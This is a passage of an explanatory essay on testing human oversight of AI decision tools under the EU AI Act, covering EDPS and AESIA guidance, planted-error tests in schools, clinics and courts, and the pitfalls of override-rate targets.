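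Random samples contain few errors when a system is usually right. If it is right 98% of the time, a random 10% sample of 1,000 decisions will contain about two errors. Auditors who want to know how staff handled 40 real errors would have to recheck about 2,000 decisions. The EDPS also warns that sampling usually happens too late to help the people whose decisions are checked, and that people whose decisions aren't checked may never learn of an error. It recommends checking more of the risky and low-confidence cases.

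Neither document is binding. The EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation and that the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance. The EDPS does not supervise national hospitals, schools or courts, but they are free to use the checklist.

### Spain's "forced error" mode

In its guide to Article 14, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, suggests that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. This mode deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how staff respond. The deployer would use it before introducing the system and later to train staff.

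One of AESIA's examples is an insulin pump whose AI system proposes doses for a doctor to approve. In the test, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. This test is stricter than counting overrides, because a doctor who replaces one wrong dose with another fails it.

AESIA also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did. Article 12 of the Act does not expressly require this, but nobody can count overrides without both records.

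The guide is not legally binding, even in Spain. AESIA wrote it to help companies until the European standards are ready, and planned to revise it once the Digital Omnibus had passed.

### Forty planted errors among 1,000 results

Suppose a group of schools wants to test a program that proposes a pass or a fail for each exam script. The schools take 1,000 scripts from an earlier year that two examiners had independently given the same result. The program displays that result for 960 scripts and the opposite result for the other 40. Each of ten teachers reviews 100 scripts, including four with a planted error. At the usual two minutes per script, each teacher needs 3 hours and 20 minutes.

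In this invented example, the teachers change 28 of the wrong results and 48 of the correct ones.

| | Results shown | Changed | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Correct results | 960 | 48 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.6% |

After the teachers' review, 60 results are wrong, compared with 40 before it, even though the teachers caught 70% of the errors. They missed 12 errors and added 48. A test that counted only the planted errors would have missed the 48 new ones. By the accuracy formula in the previous section, these teachers would improve results only if the program were less than about 93% accurate.

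The needless-override rate is fairly precise because it is based on 960 results. The error-catching rate is based on only 40, so it could plausibly be anything from just over half to more than four fifths. Even if the teachers had caught all 40 errors, their true rate could be as low as 91%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 40 errors as independent, but one tired teacher could miss all four of hers.

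This makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Suppose the schools double the time per script and repeat the test with new scripts, and the teachers now catch 34 of 40. That is an improvement of 15 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from 3 points worse to 33 points better. This test does not prove that the extra time works, though the schools may well be right to keep it.

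To measure the share of errors that teachers catch to within about 5 points either way, the schools would need about 320 planted errors. At the same proportion of errors, that means 8,000 scripts and about 267 hours of review. They could instead put all 320 among 1,000 scripts, but then almost a third of the results would be wrong, and the teachers would soon stop trusting the program. Many laboratory experiments on automation bias had the same problem. Several schools or hospitals that use the same product could pool their tests, and the provider is well placed to organise this.

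Nobody should use the individual scores in an appraisal. A teacher who catches 70% of errors on average has about an 8% chance of catching no more than one out of four. Among ten equally good teachers, it is more likely than not that at least one will do that badly. The head teacher might then send her for retraining when she was only unlucky.

The schools should plant mistakes the program has actually made, because the kind of error matters as much as the number. A pass for an almost blank script is easy to spot, but the program's real errors may come from misreading a line of handwriting. The schools have also made the test easier by leaving out scripts on which the examiners disagreed, since many of these would be close to the pass mark.

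Teachers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. If they miss half the errors when they expect them, they are unlikely to do better in their ordinary work.

### Planting errors in clinics and courts

To avoid that problem, a school or hospital could plant errors in real work without warning. Airports already do something similar, called threat image projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she caught each one.

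This is fairly safe because the bag contains no weapon, so nobody boards with a gun if the screener misses the picture. But a planted error in a hospital can put a patient at risk, for example if the hospital changes an AI result from "suspicious" to "normal" for a woman who has cancer and the radiologist misses the error. The hospital could plan to correct the result later the same day, but that correction could fail too, and the patient has neither agreed to the risk nor gained anything from it.

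AESIA wants the forced-error mode to run only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. The EDPS is less strict and allows planted errors where they neither affect individuals nor harm the operator's performance. I think AESIA's rule is right for any output about a real person whose case is still open. Under the EDPS's condition, testers could add a fictional case, such as an old mammogram under an invented name.

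Even an extra test case takes time from real patients, and somebody has to keep the invented patient off the recall list. A radiologist who has just learned that a "normal" tag was planted may also distrust the next few correct tags, which would harm her performance in the EDPS's sense.

In court, I see no acceptable way to plant an error in a live case. If the test left the customer's email out of the draft in the boiler dispute and the judge did not notice, the customer would lose because of an experiment, possibly without a right to appeal. Even if she noticed, either party could ask whether a court that plants errors in its own drafts had given them a fair hearing. A fictional case is not a real alternative when the judge has to hear the parties.

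Clinics and courts have safer substitutes:

- **Closed cases.** Judges can review drafts based on old files with the names removed, some of them with an important document missing from the summary. Only the judge should see her own score, because an authority that ranked judges by how they treat AI drafts could put pressure on their decisions.
- **A blind second opinion.** A second doctor reads a random sample of current cases without seeing the AI result or her colleague's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. This finds real errors, sometimes early enough to help the patient, but needs many cases.
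- **Work without the system.** The EDPS checklist recommends testing regularly how people decide without the software. This would show whether they are losing the skill they need to disagree with it.

Staff should know that these tests take place, though not necessarily when. Otherwise the first person to find a planted error may think management is trying to catch her out.

### When the override rate becomes a target

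Tests with known errors are laborious, and managers may prefer a number they already have, such as how often staff override the system. The EDPS checklist lists override frequency, alongside the error-detection rate, as a possible performance indicator for oversight, but override frequency is ambiguous. The EDPS writes that police agreement with VioGén in 95% of cases may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers use their own judgement.

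A low override rate may mean that the system is rarely wrong or that staff are not looking closely. Equal rates can mislead too, as they did in the X-ray example with Doctors A and B.

A regulator might try to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring staff to override a minimum share of outputs. If the minimum were 5% and the system were right 98% of the time, staff would have to change 50 of every 1,000 outputs, although only 20 were wrong. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to change 30 correct outputs to comply. Teachers reviewing marks out of 20 could meet the minimum by raising some 12s to 13s. They would then appear in the log to be exercising independent judgment, even if they had left the seriously wrong marks unchanged.

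A maximum number of overrides, like the hospital's quota of five in the earlier example, would be just as harmful. The EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent intervention is badly designed and should not go into use. That is a good reason to investigate a high override rate, but not to cap it. The safety-net alerts in German breast screening were worth having even though radiologists rejected about half of them.

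Speed targets can undermine oversight even when there are no targets for overrides. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, managers rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

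A target for catching planted errors is safer, because the organisation knows the right answers. The target must also count correct outputs that staff wrongly change, since a teacher who reversed every result would catch all 40 errors. The planted errors must vary from test to test, or staff will learn to recognise them.

The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 6% to 1% in the month after an update, the program may have improved, or the new screen may have made marks harder to change. The school can find out which by having someone re-mark a sample of the scripts where teachers accepted the program's mark.
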